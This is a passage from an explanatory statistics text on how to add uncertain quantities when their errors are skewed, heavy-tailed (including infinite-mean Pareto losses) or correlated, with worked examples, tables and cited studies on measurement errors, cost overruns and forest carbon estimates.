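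Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, explains the mistake using two errors. The method allows for both being high or both being low, but not for one being high and the other low, which happens half the time.

For the ten delays, the upper quartile is 0.69 months above the median and the lower quartile 0.41 months below it. Multiplying both distances by √10 gives a total of 6.9 (+2.2, −1.3), or a range of 5.6 to 9.1 months. That range contains the actual total only 37% of the time, and even its upper end is below the true median of 9.7. For ten of D'Agostini's triangular quantities, the method instead overestimates the total, giving 5.00 (+0.69, −2.07) when the correct total has a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

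Widening the errors doesn't fix this, because the main fault is in the central value. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of measurements of an ytterbium isotope, uses the larger of two unequal errors on both sides, and acknowledges that this overestimates the error. The same rule would give the ten delays a range of 4.7 to 9.1 months, which still excludes the true median.

### Adding means, variances and third moments

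Barlow's remedy is to add only quantities that do add. Two of them are the mean and the variance. The third is the third moment, the average cubed distance from the mean, which is positive when the long tail is on the high side. If a and b are the distances of two inputs from their means, then

(a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab² + b³

When the inputs are independent, the two middle terms average zero, so the third moment of the total is the sum of the inputs' third moments.

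A median and two errors don't determine these three numbers, so one has to assume a shape. Barlow uses two models, both of which treat the quantity as a function of a hidden normal variable u with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one, the quantity rises along a straight line on each side of the median, with a steeper slope on the longer side. This gives two halves of different normal curves joined at the median. In the other, the quantity follows a parabola:

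x = m + au + bu²

where m is the median, a sets the width and b sets the skew. The calculation for the parabola goes as follows.

1. Find a and b for each input. With 68% errors, a is half the sum of σ₊ and σ₋, and b is half their difference. With quartiles, a is the width of the IQR divided by 1.349, and b is the sum of the quartiles minus twice the median, divided by 0.910.
2. Calculate each input's mean, m + b, its variance, a² + 2b², and its third moment, 6a²b + 8b³.
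3. Add up the means, the variances and the third moments.
4. Find the b of the total from b = T/(6V − 4b²), where V is the total variance and T the total third moment. Start with b = 0 on the right, and put each answer back in until it stops changing.
5. The total then has a = √(V − 2b²), and its median is its mean minus b.
6. For the quartiles of the total, put u = −0.6745 and u = 0.6745 into the parabola.

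For one delay, a is 0.814 and b is 0.316. These give a mean of 1.01, a variance of 0.86 and a third moment of 1.51, whereas the true values are 1, 1 and 2. Ten delays together have a mean of 10.1, a variance of 8.6 and a third moment of 15.1. Step 4 gives b = 0.294, so the median is 9.8 months.

The model with two half-normal curves uses the same steps with different formulas. If D = σ₊ − σ₋ and S = σ₊² + σ₋², the mean is m + D/√(2π), the variance is S/2 − D²/(2π), and the third central moment is (1.5DS − 0.68D³)/√(2π). For quartiles, dividing their distances from the median by 0.6745 gives σ₊ and σ₋.

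| Method for the ten delays | Median (months) | IQR (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact convolution | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.9 |
| Adding medians and quartiles | 6.9 | 2.9 to 13.9 |
| Upper and lower errors in quadrature separately | 6.9 | 5.6 to 9.1 |
| Adding moments, two half-normals | 8.5 | 6.9 to 10.4 |
| Adding moments, parabola | 9.8 | 8.0 to 11.9 |
| Normal distribution with the true mean and variance | 10.0 | 7.9 to 12.1 |

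The astronomers Laursen, Sommer-Larsen and colleagues (2018) tested the half-normal version more widely in *Chasing Lyman α-emitting galaxies at z=8.8*. They drew pairs of skewed distributions of four kinds and compared the approximate sums with the convolutions. They measured skewness as the third moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Adding the upper and lower errors separately in quadrature put the central value off by more than 1% above a skewness of about 0.5, and by more than 10% above about 5. Adding moments kept the error within 1% up to a skewness of 8 or 9.

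Those percentages are relative to the central value, so they look smaller when the value is large compared with its errors. For two of the one-month delays, each with a skewness of 2, the median is 2% too low when adding moments from the 68% ranges and 17% too low with the usual method.

The last row of the table uses only each delay's mean and variance, with no model of the skew, and its quartiles are within about 0.2 months of the exact ones. D'Agostini therefore wants scientists to always publish the mean and standard deviation of a skewed result. Laursen and colleagues prefer the median and a 68% range, partly because the median always lies inside that range and doesn't depend on whether one works in logs. A median is easier to interpret, but anyone who adds the result to something else needs the mean, so a skewed estimate should come with both.

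### How much depends on the model

Barlow and colleagues tested 14 models on the same sums. The table compares three of them with the usual method for two pairs of independent errors. The shift is the distance from the sum of the two medians to the median of the total.

| Method | Two errors of (+1.2, −0.8) | Two errors of (+1.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower in quadrature separately | +1.70, −1.13, no shift | +2.12, −0.71, no shift |
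| Two half-normals | +1.62, −1.22, shift 0.16 | +1.93, −0.97, shift 0.41 |
| Parabola | +1.64, −1.25, shift 0.20 | +2.07, −1.12, shift 0.53 |
| Lognormal | +1.70, −1.26, shift 0.19 | +2.42, −0.91, shift 0.35 |

For the milder pair, the three models differ by at most 0.08. For the more lopsided pair, the upper error ranges from 1.93 to 2.42, and four of the 14 models could not represent the inputs. Barlow and colleagues recommend always using at least two models. If the answers differ, the quoted errors don't contain enough information to choose between them, and one needs the full distribution of each input.

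The tilted measuring device is a more extreme case because a tilt of one standard deviation either way lowers the calculated height by 5 mm, so both errors have the same sign. The parabola gives the correct mean height of 995 mm and standard deviation of 7 mm, whereas the half-normal model gives 996 mm and 3 mm.

Simulation avoids the algebra but still requires a choice of model. *Near-Threshold Dynamics of χc1(3872) and Tcc+(3875) States via Effective Range Expansion* (2026), a study of two exotic particles, uses 50,000 random draws. When a mass has unequal errors, it uses the half-normal model, with different standard deviations above and below the central value.

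The same notation can also have different meanings. *HyperIso* (2026) describes a particle physics program that reports a mean and standard deviation if the simulated result is not very skewed, and otherwise a most probable value with two errors. The second format usually joins two half-normal curves of equal height instead of equal area. With 10 (+2, −1), the value then has a 67% chance of being above 10, compared with 50% if 10 is the median. Putting one kind of result into formulas for the other gives the wrong mean.

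A more serious mistake is to confuse an instrument's errors with the uncertainty in the true value, which can reverse the direction of the skew. Barlow and colleagues imagine an instrument that is equally likely to read high or low, with a standard deviation of 5 for high readings and 1 for low ones. The instrument's errors are (+5, −1). But when a reading is far too high, the true value is far below it, so a reading of 11.7 gives a range for the true value of 11.7 (+1, −5). Before adding skewed errors, one has to check which of the two a source has quoted.

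### How fast skewness fades

For n independent inputs with the same distribution, the total third moment is n times that of one input, and the total standard deviation is √n times as large. Dividing the first by the cube of the second gives

skewness of the total = skewness of one input / √n

One exponential delay has a skewness of 2. The total of four delays has a skewness of 1, falling to 0.63 for ten delays and 0.2 for a hundred. For ten delays, a normal distribution approximates the quartiles fairly well, but it underestimates the upper tail. The total has a 1% chance of exceeding 18.8 months, compared with 17.4 months under the normal distribution.

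Skewness fades much more slowly if one input dominates. Adding ten exponential delays, each with a mean of 1 month, to a single exponential delay with a mean of 10 months lowers the skewness only from 2 to 1.75, because the large delay accounts for 100 of the total variance of 110.

The distance between the total's median and mean also shrinks relative to the spread as n grows. For mild skew, step 4 of the parabola calculation gives this distance as b ≈ T/(6V). T and V both grow in proportion to n, so the distance stays about the same. For exponential delays it is about a third of a month whether there are ten delays or a hundred, while the standard deviation grows from 3.2 to 10 months.

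Skew in the inputs can matter even when there are many of them. Barlow advises quoting 4.56 (+1.61, −1.59) as 4.6 ± 1.6, which is sensible for a few inputs. But small shifts in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of inputs. An error of (+1.1, −0.9) is almost symmetric, but the median of the total of a hundred such independent errors is 8 to 10 above the sum of their medians, depending on the model. That shift is comparable to the total's standard deviation of about 10. D'Agostini worries more about teams that replace unequal errors with equal ones without moving the central value than about teams that publish unequal errors, because readers can still correct a result published with unequal errors.

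## Heavy-tailed errors

Some errors have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, so adding them in quadrature understates the uncertainty of their total. For errors with the heaviest tails, even interval arithmetic, which usually gives too wide a range, gives one that is too narrow.

The tail index α measures how heavy a power-law tail is. Far from the median, the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. If α is 1, doubling x halves the chance of exceeding it, and if α is 3, doubling x cuts the chance to an eighth. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite or undefined when α is 1 or less. Normal, exponential and lognormal tails eventually fall faster than any power of x, so these distributions have finite means and variances.

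### How the range of a sum grows

If independent quantities have the same stable distribution, their sum has that distribution too, except that it is wider and may be shifted. The normal distribution is stable. All other stable distributions have a tail index below 2, and Chen and Wang (2024) describe them in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a review of very heavy tails in finance and insurance.

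One can work out how much wider the sum is from the characteristic function, a transform that contains the same information as the distribution. For a symmetric stable distribution centred on zero, it is

φ(θ) = e^(−|θ|^α)

When one adds independent quantities, their characteristic functions multiply. For the sum of n such quantities this gives

e^(−n|θ|^α) = e^(−|n^(1/α) θ|^α)

The right-hand side is the characteristic function of one input multiplied by n^(1/α), so the IQR of the sum is n^(1/α) times the IQR of one input. The normal distribution is the case α = 2, which gives √n. The width scales the same way for skewed stable distributions.

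Interval arithmetic always multiplies the width by n, which is exact when α is 1, too wide when α is above 1, and too narrow when α is below 1. The table shows the effect for ten inputs.

| Distribution of each input | α | IQR of the total ÷ IQR of one input | Coverage of the summed quartile ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 3.2 | 97% |
| Symmetric stable | 1.5 | 4.6 | 80% |
| Cauchy | 1 | 10 | 50% |
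| Lévy | 0.5 | 100 | 31% |

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. If both stages of the two-stage project had independent Cauchy distributions with quartiles at 8 and 12 months, the IQR of the total would be 16 to 24 months, the same as interval arithmetic gives. Every other percentile would also add. Cheung's proof that percentiles add only under perfect positive dependence doesn't apply here, because it covers inputs with finite means and a Cauchy distribution has no mean. Averaging readings with Cauchy errors doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The sum of ten readings is ten times as uncertain as one reading, so their average is as uncertain as one.

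The Lévy distribution has only positive values and an infinite mean. Its cumulative distribution function is

P(X ≤ x) = 2 − 2Φ(1/√x)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this to 25%, 50% and 75% gives a lower quartile of 0.76, a median of 2.2 and an upper quartile of 9.8. For the sum of ten independent Lévy quantities, n^(1/α) is 10² = 100, so the sum has a median of 220 and quartiles of 76 and 985. Adding the quartiles of the inputs gives 7.6 to 98.5, which is a tenth of the correct width. The sum lies above that range 69% of the time and almost never below it.

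This happens because one very large value usually dominates the sum. Ten inputs give ten chances of drawing such a value, and the largest of ten Lévy draws is typically about a hundred times as large as a single draw.

### Pareto losses with an infinite mean

Few real quantities have a stable distribution. Insurers more often describe large losses with the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved that if several independent losses have the same Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, every percentile of their average is higher than the same percentile of a single loss. Every percentile of the total is therefore higher than the sum of the same percentiles of the individual losses.

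The proof is short for two equally weighted losses, A and B, when α is 1 and the smallest possible loss is 1. The chance that a single loss is at least x is then 1/x.

1. Each loss is at least 1. If either loss is at least 2x − 1, the two add up to at least 2x, so their average is at least x.
2. Each loss has a probability of 1/(2x − 1) of being that large. Because the losses are independent, the chance that at least one of them is that large is 2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)².
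3. This simplifies to (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)². Multiplied by x, it is (4x² − 3x)/(4x² − 4x + 1), which is greater than 1 whenever x is greater than 1.
4. The chance that the average is at least x is therefore greater than 1/x, the chance for a single loss.

For x = 4, a single loss has a 25% chance of being at least 4. The argument gives the average of two losses at least a 26.5% chance of reaching 4. The exact figure is 31%, because the average can also reach 4 when both losses are moderately large. The total of the two losses has an interquartile range of 3.3 to 9.8, whereas adding the quartiles of the individual losses gives 2.7 to 8. This added range contains the total 58% of the time, but both its ends are too low.

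Chen and colleagues use the same two cases for unequal weights and extend the result to more losses by adding one at a time. For α below 1, they raise Pareto losses with index 1 to the power 1/α, which gives Pareto losses with index α. This stretches large losses more than small ones, so stretching the losses and then averaging them gives a value at least as large as averaging them first and then stretching the average.

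The result cannot hold when the mean is finite. The mean of a distribution is the average of its percentiles, so if every percentile of the average loss were higher than that of a single loss, its mean would be higher too. But the average of several identically distributed losses has the same mean as one of them. When the losses have an infinite mean, both means are infinite, so there is no contradiction.

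Whatever its reserves, an insurer with one such loss would therefore be more likely to run out of money if it swapped half of that loss for half of another insurer's. The opposite is true of gains, such as the profits from inventions, which one should spread as widely as possible. The idea predates the theorem, as the economist Eugene Fama published an early result of this kind for stable distributions in 1965, according to *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026).

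Several papers have since extended the theorem. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares portfolios that are already diversified and shows that spreading a fixed total exposure more evenly raises every percentile, so an equal split is the worst choice for losses. It also proves a version for one form of positive dependence. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (Zeng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studies which other families of distributions behave this way, and gives the exact conditions for losses that are the sum of a random number of claims.

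In *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, Vincent (2026) allows the losses to have different distributions. The paper compares the weighted average with a single loss picked at random, with the weights as probabilities, and gives conditions under which the average is higher at every percentile. Whether these conditions hold can depend on the weights. For Pareto losses rounded to whole numbers, the result holds with equal weights but can fail with unequal ones.

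### How heavy the tails of real errors are

Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, compared about 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities from medical trials, nuclear and particle physics, and interlaboratory comparisons. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by their uncertainties added in quadrature. If the errors were independent and normal and the stated uncertainties were right, this ratio would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and 5 in fewer than one pair in a million.

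| Measurements | Pairs that differ by more than 2 combined uncertainties | By more than 5 | Fitted tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, for comparison | 4.6% | 0.00006% | none |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 1.6 |

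The last column comes from fitting Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom equal the tail index, and with one degree of freedom it is the Cauchy distribution. Bailey estimates that single measurements have slightly heavier tails than the differences between them, with an index between 1.5 and 2.8 for the rows above.

Some large disagreements were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported a radioactivity of 139,352 becquerels per kilogram for water when the true figure was about 31. Others took years to explain. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a figure for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted value, and it took eight years to trace the error to a wrong assumption about the apparatus.

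The medical figure is harder to interpret, because trials in different populations can disagree without any error. Such differences don't explain the comparisons between laboratories, which have the heaviest tails even though the laboratories didn't know the expected value or each other's results. Bailey also found that physics measurements made close together in time agree better than those made far apart. This suggests that physicists are influenced by earlier results or share methods, in which case independent measurements would disagree even more.

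Extra care brings errors closer to a normal distribution in some fields. When Bailey looked only at the six national laboratories with the most results, the index was about 10 for physical standards such as length and mass, which is fairly close to normal, but about 2 for chemical analyses.

Uncertainty about the size of an error is one likely cause of heavy tails. Suppose an error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, but there is a 5% chance that something has gone wrong and the standard deviation is 10. The chance of an error larger than 5 is then about 3%. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) contains a more general derivation. If the size of a normal error is uncertain in a particular way, the error has a Student's t distribution, with heavier tails when that uncertainty is greater. Bailey suggests that researchers' own checks produce roughly this pattern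 by catching large hidden errors more often than small ones.

*Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) reports similar evidence from machine-learning predictions of the properties of materials and chemicals. Heavy tails were common both in the errors and in the errors divided by the stated uncertainties. They made the standard checks on stated uncertainties unreliable, because those checks average squared errors and a few extreme values dominate the average.

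Bailey's fitted indices are all above 1, so interval arithmetic doesn't become too narrow for these errors. Stable distributions also fitted his data much worse than Student's t did. For ten independent errors with an index of 3, a typical value in the table, the exact IQR of the total is about 4.2 times as wide as that of one error. Adding the IQR widths in quadrature gives 3.2 times, about a quarter too narrow. Interval arithmetic gives 10 times, and the resulting range covers 87% of the total's probability.

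### Cost overruns

Cost overruns have heavier tails than most measurement errors. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected records of 5,392 information technology projects from companies and US government agencies. They could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so a typical project was on budget, but the mean was 1.8 and the standard deviation 8.5. The highest ratio was 280, for a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

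Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, and found a tail index of 1.3. They report 2.3, the exponent of the density, which is always one higher than the tail index. With an index of 1.3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. If the total overrun of ten similar, independent projects followed the stable rule, its IQR would be about 10^(1/1.3) = 5.9 times as wide as for one project.

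They also argue that the average overrun "does not exist", because the index falls below 1 in fits to only the projects above some cut-off between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. That conclusion is too strong, because their own best fit has a finite mean and the higher cut-offs leave far fewer projects to fit. The power law did fit better than a lognormal distribution, and held for small, medium and large budgets. Delays had lighter tails than costs, with an index of 2.3 for 962 projects.

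*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) extended the work to 11,011 projects of 23 types.

| Project type | Number of projects | Mean actual cost ÷ estimate | Projects more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
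| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |

They conclude that projects built from standard repeated units, such as solar cells, have finite risk while others have infinite risk. The difference in average overruns is clear, but the difference in tails is harder to establish. Only one of the 41 solar projects went more than 50% over budget, which is little evidence of how often a solar farm might cost five times its estimate.

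### Can a quantity with an upper limit have an infinite mean?

A quantity with a largest possible value cannot have an infinite mean, because its mean cannot exceed that value. Nobody can lose more money than exists, and a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models because the models often fit the data better than the alternatives, and because averages calculated from such data may never settle.

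Published tail indices include 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and from cyber attacks, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. These estimates are themselves uncertain. In one study of banks' losses from fraud, errors and similar failures, the estimated index was below 1 for six of eight business lines, but significantly so at the 95% level for only two.

A theoretical formula can also have an infinite mean when the quantity it approximates does not. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) gives a formula for the delay of a large construction project that has a tail index of 1, and so an infinite mean, if the delays of individual activities are lognormal. But the project's delay cannot exceed the sum of the activities' delays, and a sum of lognormal delays has a finite mean.

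It is useful to check whether the upper limit affects the result. For example, a loss that has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and an index of 0.7 has a median of $2.7 million. Its mean is $24 million if losses are capped at $1 billion and $208 million if they are capped at $1 trillion, but the quartiles are the same in both cases.

Most of the Pareto theorem also holds when losses are limited. If the two losses in the proof have a minimum of 1 and any loss above 1,000 counts as 1,000, steps 1 to 4 still work as long as 2x − 1 is no more than 1,000. The average of the two is therefore higher than a single loss at every percentile up to the 99.8th. With ten such losses, there is a 1% chance that any reaches the limit. With a thousand, the chance is 63%, so the limit starts to narrow the range of the total.

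When the mean matters, one can build the limit into the model. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) uses a Pareto distribution that stops at the estimated cost of a month-long total blackout. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) instead stretches the scale so that the limit moves to infinity while values far below it hardly change. It then fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched data and converts the result back to get a finite "shadow mean". *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to deaths in large wars. The shadow mean was up to almost three times the average death toll of the recorded wars, because the worst wars that could happen are not in the record. Such estimates still depend on the tail continuing in the same way beyond the data.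 As *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) explains, one cannot use a model to distinguish a very distant limit from no limit.

### Testing for heavy tails

A quick test for heavy tails divides the width of the input's 5–95% range by its interquartile range. It needs the 5th and 95th percentiles as well as the quartiles because quartiles leave out the tails.

| Distribution | Width of the 5–95% range ÷ width of the IQR |
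|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 2.7 |
| Student's t, index 3 | 3.1 |
| Student's t, index 2 | 3.6 |
| Cauchy | 6.3 |
| Lévy | 28 |

A normal distribution with quartiles at 8 and 12 months has a 5–95% range of about 5 to 15 months. If the planner's 95th percentile for that stage is 25 months, the normal rule will make the total look too certain.

A high ratio is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the variance is infinite. The candyfloss estimate is lognormal, so its mean and variance are finite, yet its ratio is 5.3, close to the Cauchy value. A low ratio isn't conclusive either, because the test cannot detect disasters whose probability is below 5%.

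Another test is to simulate the total and see whether the mean settles as the number of draws increases. With a tail index of 1.3, halving the sampling error of the mean takes about 20 times as many draws, instead of the usual four. For a Cauchy distribution, the mean of a million draws is as unpredictable as a single draw. For a Lévy distribution, the mean typically grows in proportion to the number of draws, from about 2,200 after a thousand to 22,000 after ten thousand.

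This test can also mislead. If the endpoints of the candyfloss ranges were quartiles, half of the mean would come from outcomes that occur about once in 21,000 draws. Most simulations with 10,000 draws would include none of these outcomes and would give a mean far too low. Running the simulation several times with different random numbers and many more draws makes this mistake less likely. The quartiles settle quickly even when the mean is infinite, so simulation remains a good way to find the IQR of a heavy-tailed total.

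These two tests apply to a distribution already chosen, but one can also estimate the tail index directly from data. Hill's method, which Chen and Wang describe, takes the k largest values, averages the natural logs of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and inverts that average. For losses of 80, 40, 20, 16 and 10, the logs are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69, 0.47 and 0. Their average is 0.93, so the estimated index is 1.08. A common variant divides the sum of the logs by k − 1 instead of k, which gives 0.86.

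One version gives a finite mean and the other an infinite one, so five values are too few. Analysts usually take the largest 1% to 5% of a big data set and check that the estimate stays about the same as k changes. If the estimate doesn't stay stable, or is near 1, Chen and Wang advise using percentile-based methods, which work whether or not the mean is finite.

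## Errors that share a cause

If one unreliable contractor carries out every stage of a project, the stages tend to run late together rather than offset one another. Adding their uncertainties in quadrature then understates the uncertainty in the total.

### Correlation in a sum

The variances of independent inputs add because the product ab averages zero, where a and b are the distances of two inputs from their means. If the inputs tend to be high together and low together, ab has a positive average, which is called the covariance. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1. The variance of the total is then

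σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂

When one measurement is subtracted from another, the covariance term in the variance formula has a minus sign, so an error that affects both equally cancels. If the zero mark on a ruler is in the wrong place, the readings at both ends of a rod are wrong by the same amount, and subtracting them still gives the right length.

With more inputs, the formula has one such term for every pair. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so if each input has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has the same correlation r, the variance of the total is 10 + 90r.

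| Correlation between each pair | Variance of the total | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

If ten errors each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of their sum is nearly twice what it would be if they were independent. Each error can be split into a shared part with a variance of 0.3 and a separate part with a variance of 0.7. The ten separate parts add up to a variance of 7. The shared part is the same in all ten errors, so it is multiplied by ten in the sum and adds a variance of 100 × 0.3 = 30. The shared cause therefore supplies 30% of each error's variance but 81% of the total's.

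Adding more inputs doesn't remove the error they share. If the stages of the sixteen-stage project are independent and normal, the total has an IQR of 152 to 168 months. If each pair of stages has a correlation of 0.3 and the total is still normal, the IQR is 141 to 179 months. With that correlation, the project's percentage uncertainty cannot fall below √0.3, or 55%, of a single stage's, however many stages it has.

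JCGM gives an example in which the correlation is 1. A laboratory connects ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series to make a 10,000-ohm reference. It has calibrated all ten against the same standard, whose value has a standard deviation of 0.1 ohms. Any error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values by the same amount, so the total has a standard deviation of 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Adding in quadrature would wrongly give 0.32 ohms.

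### Independence needs evidence

Analysts often assume independence because they know nothing about how the inputs are related. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, argue that this ignorance doesn't justify the assumption, which needs reliable evidence or a compelling argument. Gray, Ferson and Patelli (2022), in *Distribution-Free Risk Analysis*, call independence an "extremely strong" assumption and complain that some risk analysts assume it even for body weight and skin area.

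The planner might argue that the errors in the stages are independent because the stages have different contractors, suppliers and sites. The argument should also cover the estimates themselves. If one optimistic engineer estimated every stage, all the estimates may be too low, even if nothing that happens in one stage can affect another.

A measured correlation of zero is not enough to show that two quantities are independent. Ferson and colleagues consider two quantities that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. If the two are independent, their total has a 12.5% chance of being below 14. If they are dependent but still uncorrelated, that chance can be as high as 40%.

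Two inputs can each be independent of a third and still depend on each other. For example, the rainfall in each of two neighbouring towns is independent of a coin toss, but the two rainfalls are closely related.

### Yearly noise and errors in the growth rate

Growth forecasts usually contain an error shared across years. Suppose a planner expects a town's electricity use to grow by 3% a year, measured on the log scale so that yearly rates add. Each year's growth departs from the long-run rate by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The planner is also unsure of the long-run rate, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

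The yearly departures partly cancel, so after t years they have a combined standard deviation of 2√t. An error in the long-run rate is the same every year, so it contributes 1 × t. The two sources are independent of each other and add in quadrature:

standard deviation after t years = √(4t + t²)

The last column of the table shows the result of wrongly treating the error in the rate as a new, independent error each year. All figures are in percentage points on the log scale.

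| Years ahead | From yearly noise | From the error in the rate | Combined | Combined, if the rate error were new each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 26.9 | 11.2 |

If both errors are normal, the town's electricity use after 25 years has a median of 2.1 times today's level and an IQR of 1.8 to 2.5 times. Treating the years' errors as independent gives an IQR of only 2.0 to 2.3 times. The correlation between any two years' errors is just 0.2, because the error in the rate contributes 1 of the 5 units of variance in each year, but the covariances add up over the 300 pairs of years.

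The error in the rate often depends on how much data the planner has. An average of T years of past growth has a standard deviation of 2/√T percentage points, so the 1 percentage point assumed here corresponds to four years of records. Putting this into the formula gives a variance of 4t(1 + t/T) for a forecast t years ahead. The error in the rate therefore adds more variance than the noise when the forecast covers more years than the records do. If the long-run rate drifts, the uncertainty grows even faster.

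Monthly forecasts have correlated errors too. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a page from an online forecasting textbook, explains that one can add the mean forecasts for several months but not their ranges. Its example simulates 10,000 paths for six months of Australian gas production and adds up the months within each path. The 80% range for the total extends about 7% either side of the mean. Because all the paths come from one fitted model, the range leaves out any error in the model's estimates.

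### Shared errors in a simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation should draw a shared error once per run and use that value for every item the error affects. If it draws a new value for each item, it treats the errors as independent.

Estimates of the carbon in forests show how much this matters. Surveyors measure the diameters of trees, and an equation converts each diameter to a mass. Suppose that the equation may be wrong by 10% for all trees, that individual trees differ from it by 30%, and that a forest has 1,000 trees of similar size. (Both percentages are standard deviations, and the numbers are invented.)

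| How the program draws the errors | Standard deviation of the total mass |
|---|---|
| Equation error once per run, individual differences for each tree | 10% |
| Both afresh for each tree | 1% |
| Both once per run | 32% |

The first row is correct. The differences between individual trees almost cancel out in a total of 1,000 trees, but the error in the equation does not shrink.

Pu, Campbell and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Errors in Error Propagation*, warn fellow ecologists about this mistake and admit to having made such errors themselves. They give a second example, the conversion of stream flow to millimetres of runoff, which requires dividing by the area of land that drains into the stream. That area is uncertain but the same every day, so a program that draws a new area for each day makes the yearly total look too precise.

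The same mistake can occur without simulation. Ivory Coast's estimate of its forest emissions had an uncertainty of 19% for 18 million hectares of rainforest and 24% for 9 million hectares of drier forest. Adding these in quadrature gave 15% for the whole. Pu and colleagues point out that dividing the rainforest into ten classes, each uncertain by 19%, would lower its calculated uncertainty to 6%, and a hundred classes would lower it to 1.9%, without any new information about the forest. The classes share errors in the tree equations and in wood density, so their errors don't cancel. Pu and colleagues compare this to treating 100 shares in ExxonMobil as 100 independent investments.

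They also suspect the combined figure of 15% because it is lower than both inputs. That alone is not a sign of error, since independent errors partly cancel. If the two forest types shared all their errors, the combined figure would be 21%, so the right figure depends on how much of their error is shared. This matters financially because countries with very uncertain estimates can lose up to 15% of their payments for reducing emissions.

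Some countries made a different mistake with a similar effect. They divided the spread of the simulated results by the square root of the number of draws. The result measures only how precisely the simulation estimates the mean. For two independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the total has a standard deviation of 5, but this calculation gives 0.05 after 10,000 draws. Pu and colleagues point out that a 2017 guide from the non-profit Winrock International recommended this calculation.

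### Estimating and eliciting correlations

Records of both inputs from the same occasions give a direct estimate of their correlation, but the estimate is poor if the sample is small. For two unrelated quantities, the correlation calculated from 20 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Data from 20 past projects therefore can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0 from one of 0.3, although a correlation of 0.3 between stages nearly doubles the uncertainty of a ten-stage total.

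JCGM suggests making the common cause a separate input. If a laboratory uses the same thermometer to correct two measurements, the corrections are correlated. Treating the thermometer's error as a separate input to both corrections leaves only independent errors. The planner could likewise add an input for how slow the contractor is.

This method requires knowing what the common causes are and how they act. Ferson and colleagues imagine estimating the risk that a rocket exploding over Cape Canaveral would start a wildfire in the Everglades. The analyst would have to model how the explosion breaks the rocket into fragments, and how wind, humidity and the season affect one another. At some point the modelling takes more effort than it is worth.

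Experts can instead judge the correlations. USGS's *Aggregation and Dependency* describes how the agency did this in its 1995 assessment of undiscovered oil and gas in the United States. Geologists compared pairs of plays, which are groups of possible fields with similar geology, on three attributes: the supply of oil or gas, the rock that holds it and the trap that keeps it there. They rated each attribute 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for low, moderate or high dependence, and used the average as the pair's correlation.

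USGS assumed a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of provinces within a region and treated the regions as independent. For ten equally uncertain provinces, a correlation of 0.5 gives a total with a standard deviation 7.4 times that of one province, compared with 3.2 times if they are independent. The ratings measure geological similarity, and their average may not equal the correlation between the errors in two estimates. Independence between regions is also doubtful if the agency's methods are too optimistic everywhere. Even so, a rough rating is probably closer to the true correlation than 0 or 1.

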